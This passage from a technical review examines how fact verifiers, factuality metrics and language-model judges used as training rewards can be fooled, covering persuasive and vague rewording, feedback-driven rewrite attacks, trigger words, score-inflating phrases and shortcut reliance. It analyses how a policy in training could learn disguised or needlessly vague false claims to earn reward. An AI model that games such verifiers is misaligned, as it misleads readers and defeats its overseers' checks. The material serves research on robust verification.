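Some of the verdicts counted as errors are correct. FEVER labels the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record as false, but the gold evidence supports it, describing the album as her fourth studio album and third major-label record. The paper presents a patriotic rewording of this claim as a successful attack, although the verifier was right to accept it given the evidence. The check of 690 rewrites would not necessarily show how common such faulty labels are among the successful attacks.

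### Repeated tries

No single technique fooled RoBERTa on more than 38% of false FEVER claims when it had gold evidence, but trying all 15 raised the figure to 75.9%. Simple probability accounts for most of the increase. If technique *t* succeeds with probability *pₜ*, and success with one technique says nothing about success with another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{15}(1-p_t)$$

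Each term in the product is a technique's miss rate, such as 62% for obfuscation, 75% for repetition, and 93% for slogans. Multiplying all 15 gives about 0.26, so the formula predicts that 74% of false claims get past the verifier at least once. Obfuscation and repetition alone would give 53.5%.

The close match with 75.9% may be partly luck. After the worst technique, RoBERTa's overall accuracy on FEVER was 16.4%, and it rejected practically every true claim, so nearly all its correct verdicts must have been on false claims, which make up half the test set. It therefore rejected about a third of the false claims and accepted about 67%, somewhat below the 75.9% in the same paper. On FEVEROUS, the same multiplication predicts 57%, but the observed figure is 43.4%.

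The formula gives too high an estimate when the same claims keep getting through and others fail with every technique. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B solves an average problem in one benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

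Repeated tries matter because a policy in training samples several answers to each question. Suppose it writes 16 answers that make the same false claim. If all 16 are worded plainly and the verifier rejects them all, they score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. If the wording instead gives each answer an independent 7% chance of being accepted, the verifier will accept at least one in 69% of such groups, and training can then reinforce that answer's wording.

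*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, describes a similar effect outside fact-checking. It analyses a method in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Drawing more samples per problem raises the chance that at least one solution passes the checker, whether or not it is correct. Solutions with very low pass rates, which a small sample would usually have missed, then enter the training data.

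A policy's own samples would probably resemble each other more than 15 deliberately different rewrites do, so the 69% likely overstates how well an exploit would work. Training also has to turn an occasional success into a habit that works on many questions. The figures for each technique are a better guide to how often a single habit could succeed. Against this RoBERTa verifier with gold evidence, always writing vaguely would get 38% of false claims accepted on FEVER, while the best single habit on FEVEROUS, using slogans, would get 18% accepted.

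Such a habit also backfires on true claims, because RoBERTa often rejects them when they are worded persuasively. On FEVER with gold evidence, a policy that applied persuasive techniques indiscriminately would lose 39.2 points on its true claims and gain 7.0 on its false ones, so it would benefit overall only if at least about 85% of its claims were false. That threshold would be much lower if the policy used the style only on claims it was likely to get wrong. A human attacker can do this easily, because an attacker knows which claims are false. The paper does not break down wrongful rejections by technique, so the threshold for vagueness alone cannot be calculated.

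An attacker needs very little feedback to find wordings that fool a fact verifier. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to rewrite claims and a second to study the failures and revise the first one's instructions. The second model received only the target system's answer of "true" or "false". With ten queries per claim, the attack succeeded 46.92% of the time on average against four systems, two of them commercial services. Rival attacks succeeded at most 26.56% of the time. The rewrites had to pass an automatic check that the core assertion was unchanged, and people judged that they kept the original meaning.

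Bethany and colleagues noticed that the successful rewrites were hard to read, so they simplified each claim before verification, which reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 65.18%. Simplifying a convoluted sentence can make its facts clear again, but it cannot recover a name or number that a vague sentence leaves out.

### Testing whether the false claim survives

High success rates can be misleading if nobody checks the rewrites closely. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms to fool text classifiers. In one film review, an attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling", so a classifier would have been right to change its verdict from positive to negative. When the researchers tightened one attack's checks on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to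 under 20%.

The potency score that Thorne and Vlachos devised for the 2019 fact-checking competition already penalised faulty claims. But people had to inspect the submissions, and because the attackers were writing new claims, there was often no original claim whose meaning they had to preserve.

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) automates a stricter check. It illustrates the need for one with two rewrites of the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. Mistral-7B's version dates the film to 2007 and adds a rumour that filming took place in 2005. In GPT-4.1's version, insider reports indicate that the film was made in 2010. Both rewrites changed the verifier's verdict, so an ordinary attack success rate counts both as successes, even though Mistral-7B's no longer contains the false claim. GPT-4.1's still contains it by AtomEval's standard, although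 a strict reader might object that it asserts only what the reports indicated.

AtomEval breaks a claim into "atoms", each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect whether it is true, such as dates, places, quantities and negations. For the original claim, the subject could be *Reign Over Me*, the relation "is", the object "film", and the modifiers "American" and "made in 2010". A version of Llama-3-8B trained on hand-labelled examples extracts the atoms.

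The preservation test then turns each atom of the original claim back into a sentence. An entailment model checks whether the rewrite implies that sentence, and explicit rules compare dates, quantities and words such as "only". Every original atom has to pass, so a rewrite can add material but cannot lose any. "An American film from around the end of the decade" would fail, because it doesn't imply the year 2010.

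In the notation used earlier for attack success rate, with *A(x)* for the atoms of the original claim *x*, the preservation test is

$$H(x,x') = \prod_{a \in A(x)} \text{Pres}(a,x')$$

where Pres equals 1 if the rewrite *x′* preserves the atom and 0 if not. A single lost atom therefore makes *H* zero. The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) is

$$\text{VASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]\cdot H(x_i,x'_i)$$

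The validity-aware rate has the same denominator as the ordinary rate but counts a changed verdict only if the reworded text still makes the original false claim. Suppose a verifier initially judges 100 false claims correctly, rewording changes 40 of those verdicts, and five of those 40 rewrites preserve the claim. The ordinary rate is 40% and the validity-aware rate is 5%.

Two expert annotators checked AtomEval on 400 rewrites, and its decisions matched their final labels 87.5% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that the annotators considered about 180 of the rewrites valid, while AtomEval passed about 210, including 40 that the annotators rejected. On this sample, it therefore accepted invalid rewrites more often than it rejected valid ones.

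### How many attacks remain

Cen and colleagues applied the test to rewrites of 400 false FEVER claims. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim in five ways, given the gold evidence but no feedback from a verifier. The rewrites were tested against two verifiers trained on FEVER, one built on Gemma-7B and the other on the much older BERT. Each cell shows the ordinary success rate, then the validity-aware rate.

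| Type of rewriting | Rewriter | Against Gemma-7B | Against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty or reworded | GPT-4.1 | 17.07% → 2.40% | 12.69% → 10.27% |
| Chatty or reworded | Mistral-7B | 40.53% → 4.80% | 25.68% → 9.67% |
| Complex sentences | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% → 7.47% | 57.10% → 51.66% |
| Complex sentences | Mistral-7B | 68.27% → 8.80% | 90.03% → 15.11% |
| Mixing in other facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.53% → 8.27% | 31.12% → 13.29% |
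| Mixing in other facts | Mistral-7B | 37.07% → 4.27% | 58.61% → 14.20% |
| Omitting details | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% → 2.13% | 25.08% → 1.51% |
| Omitting details | Mistral-7B | 78.40% → 0.27% | 49.85% → 0.00% |
| Adding an unsupported detail | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% → 2.93% | 11.18% → 11.18% |
| Adding an unsupported detail | Mistral-7B | 41.87% → 6.67% | 38.97% → 12.69% |

Omission shows the largest gap between changing the verdict and preserving the claim. Mistral's omissions changed Gemma's verdict on 294 of 375 claims, but only one of those rewrites preserved the false claim, partly because the rewriter's instructions were to remove or weaken factual details. Omission still had the highest ordinary success rate of each rewriter's attacks on Gemma. With a filter that discards rewrites too dissimilar from the original, the success rate of Mistral's omissions drops to 32.00%, below the 44.53% for its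 complex sentences. The rate for GPT-4.1's omissions barely drops, to 40.27%, and stays well above those of its other attacks.

Complex sentences written by GPT-4.1 are the main exception. They add further statements, time relations or ambiguous names to the claim. Of the 189 that succeeded against BERT, 171 were valid. One such rewrite turns the false claim "Danger UXB is a desk" into a sentence about a type of desk that shares its name with a British television series. The rewrite keeps the false claim but also mentions the series, which is what *Danger UXB* actually is.

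However, the same GPT-4.1 rewrites achieved only 7.47% valid success against Gemma, and no combination in the table exceeded 8.80% against that verifier. The 51.66% rate was against a verifier built on a model from 2018. Low rates per attempt can still add up. Multiplying the ten miss rates for Gemma, as with the persuasion techniques, suggests that 39% of the false claims could get through at least once in valid form. Cen and colleagues did not measure this combined rate, and it is lower if the attempts tend to succeed on the same claims.

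To test whether the invalid attacks worked because they had lost part of the original claim, the researchers took 40 that had changed a verdict, 20 for each verifier. GPT-4.1 edited each one as little as possible to restore the original false claim. All 40 edited versions passed the preservation test, but only nine still changed the verdict, seven against BERT and two against Gemma. Most of these attacks had apparently worked because they no longer made the false claim. The sample is small. Restoring a missing fact may also make a sentence plainer, so the change in style may have contributed to some of the 31 failures.

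### What a reward would pay for

Leite and colleagues required only that a rewrite keep its true-or-false label, whereas Cen and colleagues required it to keep the proposition. For example, another rewrite of the *Danger UXB* claim calls the series "a piece of furniture". That is still false, so the rewrite would pass the label test, but it fails AtomEval's test because it no longer implies that the series is a desk. Like Leite and colleagues, Ou and colleagues allowed rewrites in their final count that did not imply the original claim.

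Leite and colleagues used the looser test because persuasion often changes the emphasis of a sentence, and automatic similarity scores rejected many rewrites whose labels had not changed. But vagueness, their most successful technique, is also the most likely to change what the claim says. The vague plover claim would fail AtomEval's test, since "about a month and a half" doesn't imply 50 days. Neither paper applies AtomEval to the persuasive rewrites, so it is unknown how much of the 38% success rate for vagueness would remain.

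Repetition would probably do better on AtomEval's test, because it usually keeps every detail of the original. Without vagueness, the other 14 techniques still give a predicted success rate of 58% in the repeated-tries calculation. Some of those rewrites would also fail the test, especially slogans, which tend to cut details. The persuasion results are therefore weaker evidence that rewording can disguise a false claim than they first appear, but they don't depend on vagueness alone.

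Neither test applies to a policy in training, because both compare a rewrite with an original false claim and the policy has no original to preserve. The policy writes an answer, and the verifier judges the claims in it. If the policy is rewarded for accepted claims, it gets the reward whether a claim is a disguised falsehood, a vague remark or a plain truth. An attack that Cen and colleagues discard as invalid could therefore earn just as much reward in training as a valid one.

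The harm depends on the kind of rewrite, though. Suppose someone asks when *Reign Over Me* came out. If the policy answers 2010 in elaborate wording and the verifier accepts it, the verifier has made a mistake and the reader learns something false. If the answer is "in the 2000s", the verifier is right to accept it, but the reader learns very little. If the policy switches to the correct year, 2007, as some of the supposedly successful rewrites of false claims did, the reward has encouraged a correct answer.

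A more accurate verifier would catch the disguised 2010, but it would not remove the incentive to be vague. If an accepted claim earns one point and a policy is 60% sure that the year is 2007, answering "2007" earns 0.6 points on average, while "in the 2000s" earns nearly the full point. The vaguer answer may be an honest way to express uncertainty, but the incentive is the same when the policy could have given the exact year with a little more effort. To discourage needless vagueness, the reward has to be higher for true claims that are more specific.

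The verifiers in both studies had no good way to respond to a vague claim. Leite and colleagues used only true and false claims, and the training data that Cen and colleagues describe contains only supported and refuted ones. For *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with web evidence, though, human annotators resolving disputes could mark a claim as too vague. The guidelines give the example "Ohio is the best state", where the meaning of "best" is unclear. A factuality reward could withhold credit from such claims, but the label would not apply to "in the 2000s", which is clear but less specific than the question asked for.

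## Entailment verifiers that take shared words for support

A vague claim can pass because little evidence can contradict it, but a claim that keeps every name and date can also pass if the verifier treats shared words as support. This reliance on shared words is mainly a weakness of entailment verifiers. If Leite and colleagues are right that their verifier took a poor match with the evidence as a sign of falsehood, it probably also tends to accept false claims that match the evidence well.

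### How overlap comes to predict support

An entailment verifier reads each passage and claim in its training data as one string, with a marker between them, and outputs a probability for each label. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss on each pair:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid \text{passage}, \text{claim})$$

Here *y* is the label that people chose. The loss is close to zero when the model gives that label a probability near 1, and it grows as the probability falls. It doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the probability, so training reinforces any feature that usually goes with the right label.

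In MNLI, a widely used crowdsourced collection of labelled sentence pairs, a passage that contains every word of a claim usually implies the claim. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs where the passage implies the claim and 261 where it doesn't. A model that answered "implied" whenever all the words matched would be right on 89% of these pairs. In about half of the exceptions, the passage has a negation that the claim lacks, as when the passage says "I don't care" and the claim says "I care". A model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation, without learning anything about who did what to whom.

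Take the passage "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the claim "The doctor paid the actor". One way to measure their overlap is to divide the number of different words they share by the number of different words in the shorter text:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W_{\text{passage}} \cap W_{\text{claim}}|}{\min(|W_{\text{passage}}|, |W_{\text{claim}}|)}$$

The passage "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains all four different words in the claim "The doctor paid the actor", so the overlap is 4/4, or 1. But the passage doesn't imply the claim, because the words "was" and "by", which the claim leaves out, show that the actor paid. The true claim, "The actor paid the doctor", uses the same four words and also has an overlap of 1, so a verifier that relied on overlap alone would have to accept both claims.

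A verifier can also wrongly accept a claim without any such reversal. Suppose the claim is that *Reign Over Me* is a 2010 film, and the passage describes it as an American film with Adam Sandler but gives no date. The verifier might accept the claim because the passage is about the same film. It might also ignore the passage and accept the claim because similarly phrased claims were usually true in its training data, or because the model had already learned to treat this one as true. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors, and fixing one may not fix the others.

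### The same words in a different relation

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, to isolate the doctor-and-actor error. The words of every claim come from its passage, but in half of the pairs the passage doesn't imply the claim. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were nearly always right when the passage implied the claim, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it didn't, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

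Earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed its errors mostly to the training data rather than to an inability to process grammar. Adding HANS-like pairs to that data reduced the problem. The template sentences are artificial, though, and a 0% score on them doesn't mean that BERT would accept every false claim that reuses the evidence's words.

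Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that models can come to rely less on the shortcut without a special remedy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes and tested them after one pass through the training data and after six. The table shows accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs and on the word-overlap part of HANS.

| Model | Passes through the data | Ordinary pairs | HANS, claim implied | HANS, claim not implied |
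|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap between the last two columns. BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but nearly half of that drop came from lower accuracy on claims that the passage does imply. Its average accuracy over both kinds of pair rose only from about 50% to 53%, so longer training mostly made it more reluctant to accept any claim. RoBERTa-large did learn to tell the two kinds apart, with an average accuracy of 96%.

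Standard MNLI scores barely reflect any of this, so a developer who relies on them could easily choose a verifier that fails on reversed relations, or stop training before the shortcut fades.

Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, such as the few hundred MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut. In partial support, they found that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were much better than smaller ones at predicting improbable sentences but only slightly better at predicting probable ones. Larger size did not eliminate errors, and on a paraphrase test with pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", the best model still called 58% of the mismatched pairs paraphrases.

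Small models still have this weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) found that BERT-base, trained in the ordinary way, rejected only 9.5% of the HANS overlap claims it should have rejected. The paper's method looks for shortcuts in the training data, then trains the main model alongside predictions based on those shortcuts, so that the main model gains less by learning them. This raised the figure to 54.3%, while scores on ordinary pairs fell by less than one point, but results varied widely between training runs. A verifier built on such a small model in 2026 could still fail much as BERT did in 2019.

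### Verdicts that ignore the evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims with the evidence removed. It still chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The leading verifier that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reported a similar 61.5% for RoBERTa without evidence and 88.9% with it. When the claims were limited to supported and refuted ones, RoBERTa reached 79.1% without evidence and 92.2% with it.

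Much of this came from the way annotators had made claims false. They often added a negation, so negative phrasing gave the label away. Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases *w* by how strongly they point to a label *l*:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual, and the factor in front keeps very rare phrases from ranking at the top. "Did not" ranked first for refuted claims, and 83% of its occurrences in the training data were in claims with that label.

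They then built a test that makes such clues useless. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence that contradict the first ones but stand in the same relation to each other. Crossing the two pairs gives four cases:

| Claim | Evidence describing Roth as English | Evidence describing Roth as American |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor." | supported | refuted |
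| "Tim Roth is an American actor." | refuted | supported |

In the new cases, each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the label can't be predicted from the claim alone. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new cases, and the leading verifier's fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Giving extra weight to training claims with phrases that usually go with the opposite label raised BERT to 61.6%. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the best of several later remedies reached 66.3%, still closer to guessing than to the ordinary scores.

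The low scores may have more than one cause. Half of the evidence in the test is invented, such as the description of Roth as American. A model trained on facts about Roth from elsewhere could fail because it relies on them instead of the passage, even if the claim's phrasing has no effect on it. Schuster and colleagues doubted that world knowledge explained most of the claim-only accuracy. An older model that began with random word representations, and so with no outside knowledge, scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% when it began with pretrained ones. That comparison provides little evidence about today's language models, which contain far more world knowledge.

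Labels can also be predicted better than chance from the claims alone in datasets other than FEVER. Usmanova and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the claims from four datasets and scored them with macro-F1, which averages a score for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The classifiers beat random guessing by 6.5 points on expert-written biomedical claims, 13.7 on real claims checked against the web and 26.7 on climate claims from social media. On the climate claims, a word-counting classifier that used no evidence had an accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 39.7% for the better of two competition-winning verifiers that searched for evidence.

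If a verifier associates negation with falsehood, adding a negation does not increase the policy's reward. But the same verifier may be too lenient towards false claims in plain affirmative form, such as the one that dates *Reign Over Me* to 2010. Language models mostly make factual statements in this form, so their errors could pass without any unusual wording. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

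### Single words that change the verdict

If phrases in a claim can give away its label, an attacker might change the verdict by adding one. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched for "triggers", single words that change a verifier's verdict on many different claims when placed in front of them. Their target was a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER, with gold evidence for the supported and refuted claims. To avoid testing every word in the vocabulary on every claim, they estimated the effect of replacing a current trigger *a* with a candidate *w*:

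$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (\mathbf{e}_w - \mathbf{e}_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_a}\mathcal{L}$$

The vectors **e** are the model's internal representations of the two words, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the loss for the attacker's chosen verdict rises fastest. The search keeps the words that should lower this loss most. It needs access to the verifier's internals, which a policy in training normally lacks.

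Eight of the 18 strongest triggers, three for each direction of attack, were negations such as "nothing", which can make a true claim false, so that the verifier is right to change its verdict. Atanasova and colleagues therefore ran a second search that also favoured words that kept the claim's meaning close to the original. Only one of the new top 18 was a negation. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten best triggers.

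| Correct label | Verdict the attacker wants | No trigger | Strongest triggers | Triggers that also keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Supported | Not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Refuted | Supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Refuted | Not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| Not enough information | Refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
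| Not enough information | Supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

The large fall to 0.060 comes from rewording true claims so that they look false, often by making them false. A factuality reward increases only when the verdict shifts towards "supported", and those shifts were small. When the rewording kept the claim's meaning, the score fell by 0.068 for refuted claims and didn't fall for unsettled ones.

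Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2 write new claims containing the milder triggers. On 156 of these, the verifier's F1 was 0.635, compared with 0.866 on the original FEVER claims. The experiment had no GPT-2 claims without triggers for comparison, so GPT-2's style may account for part of the difference. The evidence refuted only 28 of the claims, too few to show much about how often the verifier accepts false claims.

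### Six factuality metrics under stress

Developers also use entailment models to check summaries. A factuality metric scores how well a summary agrees with its source document, which serves as the evidence. Researchers stress-tested six such metrics in a study first released in 2024 and later revised. SummaC-Conv relies on an entailment model, and QuestEval relies on questions and answers about the two texts. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained specifically for this kind of checking. ChatGPT-DA prompts a general language model for a score, which makes it a language-model judge.

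The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from surface features alone whether a summary was faithful. These features included shared word pairs, shared names, the similarity of the sentences, the proportion of new words, and the length of the summary relative to the source. They used the network's predictions to separate easy cases, where such features suffice, from hard ones that require closer reading. All six metrics did substantially worse on the hard cases. This would be expected if the metrics relied on similar features, but mislabelled examples would also tend to fall among the hard cases and would lower even a perfect metric's score.

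Another test compared how metrics' scores changed when summaries were corrected for factual errors and when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased, shortened, simplified or reordered them after being told to keep the meaning. Some metrics' scores changed more after these edits than after the corrections, and SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise at all for corrected summaries. The researchers checked only samples of the edited summaries for accidental changes of meaning.

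They then tried to raise scores without adding any facts. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric rated highest. From these they chose a fragment that merely refers to the document, and they also wrote a sentence declaring that the summary agrees with its source. The results, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

- On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the phrases submitted alone, in place of a summary, scored more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries did.
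- Added to the end of a real summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did.
- The gains were often larger than those from replacing the summaries of small models such as Llama-7B with those of GPT-4 or Gemini, especially on the entailment-based and specially trained metrics.

In one hand-picked example, a statement that water has a "structural memory" scored 0.005 on MiniCheck. With the fragment attached it scored 0.49, which would just miss a cut-off of 0.5. An average gain of 0.1 to 0.15 changes a yes-or-no verdict only for texts already near the cut-off, but it would increase a reward based on the raw score every time.

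The effect also depends on what the verifier scores. A system that extracts claims and checks each one separately would probably discard the fragment, since it asserts nothing, or judge the declaration on its own, so neither would help the false claim pass. A metric that scores a whole answer at once would score the added text and the false claim together. Padding an answer with real facts is different because it can raise the average even when a verifier makes no mistakes.

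The prompted language model, ChatGPT-DA, was the most reliable of the six and the least affected by the phrases. But when the researchers altered source documents to contradict what GPT models had learned in training, the models often judged the summary by what they had learned instead of by the source.

### Judges that already know the answer

A judge can be more accurate if it also uses facts learned in training. If those facts include the 2007 release date of *Reign Over Me*, it can reject the false claim even when the search returns only the page for *Grown Ups*. But what it learned may be outdated or wrong, and good evidence may then fail to correct the error.

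Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by taking the evidence away. A language model judges a claim and cites the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, then delete whatever the model cites next, and so on. A verifier that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the support is gone. If *a₀* is its accuracy at the start and *a₁* the share of claims on which it still gives the original correct label after the first deletion, its immediate sensitivity is

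$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

For example, a hypothetical verifier that initially labels 90% of claims correctly, and still gives the same correct labels on 54% of the claims after the deletions, has a sensitivity of 0.4, where the ideal is 1. Deng and colleagues found that the sensitivity of off-the-shelf language models levelled off well below 1, because the models kept many of their "supported" and "refuted" verdicts after repeated deletions. Llama-3-8B sometimes cited an irrelevant sentence instead of the missing one. Overall, the models relied more on stored knowledge than on the evidence supplied.

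A verdict that survives the first deletion can still be justified, because another sentence in the document may support the same claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that FEVER's annotators often marked only some of the valid evidence. Repeated deletion reduces this problem because each round removes any substitute evidence the model cites, but if the model cites the wrong sentence, the real evidence can remain in the document.

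They train the model on every claim twice, once with the evidence present, where the right answer is the usual label and the sentences that justify it, and once with the evidence removed, where the right answer is "not enough information". Three other language models first search the document for valid evidence that the annotators missed, so that training doesn't penalize a verdict that the remaining text supports. On four datasets, the resulting verifiers depended more on the evidence than verifiers trained in the standard way, without losing accuracy.

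A judge that relies on stored knowledge should be least likely to accept false claims about well-known facts and most likely to accept them where that knowledge is wrong. A policy trained on much the same text may have learned the same errors, and its false statements could then pass in ordinary wording.

### The right topic without the asserted fact

By 2022 the largest RoBERTa model could mostly detect reversed relations. The error of accepting a passage because it is on the right topic has been more persistent, and the clearest recent measurement of it comes from legal citations. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave fourteen configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models a paragraph from a legal document and the text of a page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the point. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had substituted an unrelated case or a different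 page of the same case.

The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. In one example, the paragraph quotes a court on the need to read statements in context, but the substituted page discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and attributed to it a sentence that isn't there. GPT-5 invented support in this way for about two-thirds of the errors it missed.

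Reasoning before answering helped. With it, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions instead of 48.5%, and 82.0% instead of 64.0% in briefs. Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to check that the page itself supports the specific point and that quoted words really appear there. These are the results for court opinions, before and after the change of prompt:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
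|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any page, not better at telling wrong pages from correct ones. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms rose by more than its catches. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 poorly, since that model caught 15 points more of the errors while its false alarms rose by one point. Opus still accepted almost half of the wrong pages.

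Some of the apparent misses may be correct verdicts, because a neighbouring page can happen to support the same point. On a small sample, legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. Legal arguments also rely on analogy and run longer than FEVER claims, so the rates for simple facts could be much lower. Verma changed the evidence and left the claim alone, so the experiment measures how readily these models accept as support a page on the right topic, which a poor search often returns. It does not test whether rewording a claim makes them more likely to accept such a page.

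Counting shared words cannot fix this. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) notes that in biomedical text, word overlap cannot distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a hallucinated sentence that uses the same terms. Specialist training doesn't necessarily make a verifier stricter either. In the same paper, biomedical entailment models were more permissive than a general RoBERTa model, though some of the extra acceptances could be paraphrases that only a specialist model recognises.

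Developers now write warnings about this error into their prompts. The November 2026 prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells the judge that relevance is not evidence of truth and that a passage that only shares a name with the claim should be given no weight. The judge must also estimate how much of the claim the evidence covers. It may answer "supported" only if the evidence covers the whole claim, and must answer "not enough information" if the evidence is partial. Verma's results suggest that instructions like these will prevent some false acceptances but also cause some true claims to fail verification.

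Another approach is to judge relevance and factual support separately. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, paired with a source that defines it as an infinite one. The source is relevant but does not support the claim. Six language models labelled the benchmark this way, and of their 378 split decisions, 263 concerned relevance and 115 concerned factual support. They disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on topic but contradicted the claim, so some of them evidently let the contradiction affect their judgment of relevance. Eight judges then performed about equally well on factual support, with no statistically clear winner. But because the labels came from language models, if all six wrongly took an on-topic page for support, a judge that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

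## Language-model judges influenced by confidence, authority and formatting

The sentences "*Reign Over Me* came out in 2010" and "Film historians have firmly established that *Reign Over Me* came out in 2010" give the same wrong year, and the second adds no evidence. A verifier that compares claims with evidence should reject both. But a language-model judge can also be instructed to rate the quality of a whole answer, and a confident tone, a cited expert or tidy formatting might then get a false statement a higher rating.

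### What a judge receives and what it returns

Some judges receive only a question and an answer, so they rely on what they learned in training. Others also receive a correct reference answer and mainly check whether the two answers agree. The judge in a fact verifier usually receives retrieved evidence, which is harder to use than a reference answer because it may be long, incomplete or irrelevant. Style can affect the result most when these materials leave the judge uncertain.

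The form of the output matters too. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, review 45 works and distinguish judges that assess one text at a time from judges that compare two or rank several. A simple model shows why this makes a difference. Let *q* be the score that a judge would give a text in plain wording, and *b* the amount that style adds. The score for the styled text is then

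$$s = q + b$$

If the reward is the score itself, it rises by *b* whatever the text says. A judge that returns a verdict accepts a text when *s* reaches some threshold *τ*, so style turns a rejection into an acceptance only if

$$\tau - b \le q < \tau$$

A judge that chooses between texts A and B picks A when

$$(q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B) > 0$$

Style therefore decides the judge's choice only when the two texts are close in content but differ in style.

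Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 5, the pass mark is 3, and a confident tone adds 0.1. A false answer that scores 2.5 in plain wording still fails when worded confidently. But if the reward is the raw score, and a policy writes four false answers that differ only in tone, the confident one scores 2.6 and the others 2.5, so training reinforces the confident wording. Good evidence helps by moving *q* away from the threshold. A judge with a passage that gives 2007 should score the 2010 claim so low that a slight preference for confident wording makes no difference.

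Attackers can search automatically for phrases or hidden instructions that change a judge's output, and these can do more damage than ordinary style does. Al Masoud and colleagues report that such phrases inflate a text's score more easily than they make a judge prefer that text to another.

### Persuasive sentences added to flawed mathematics

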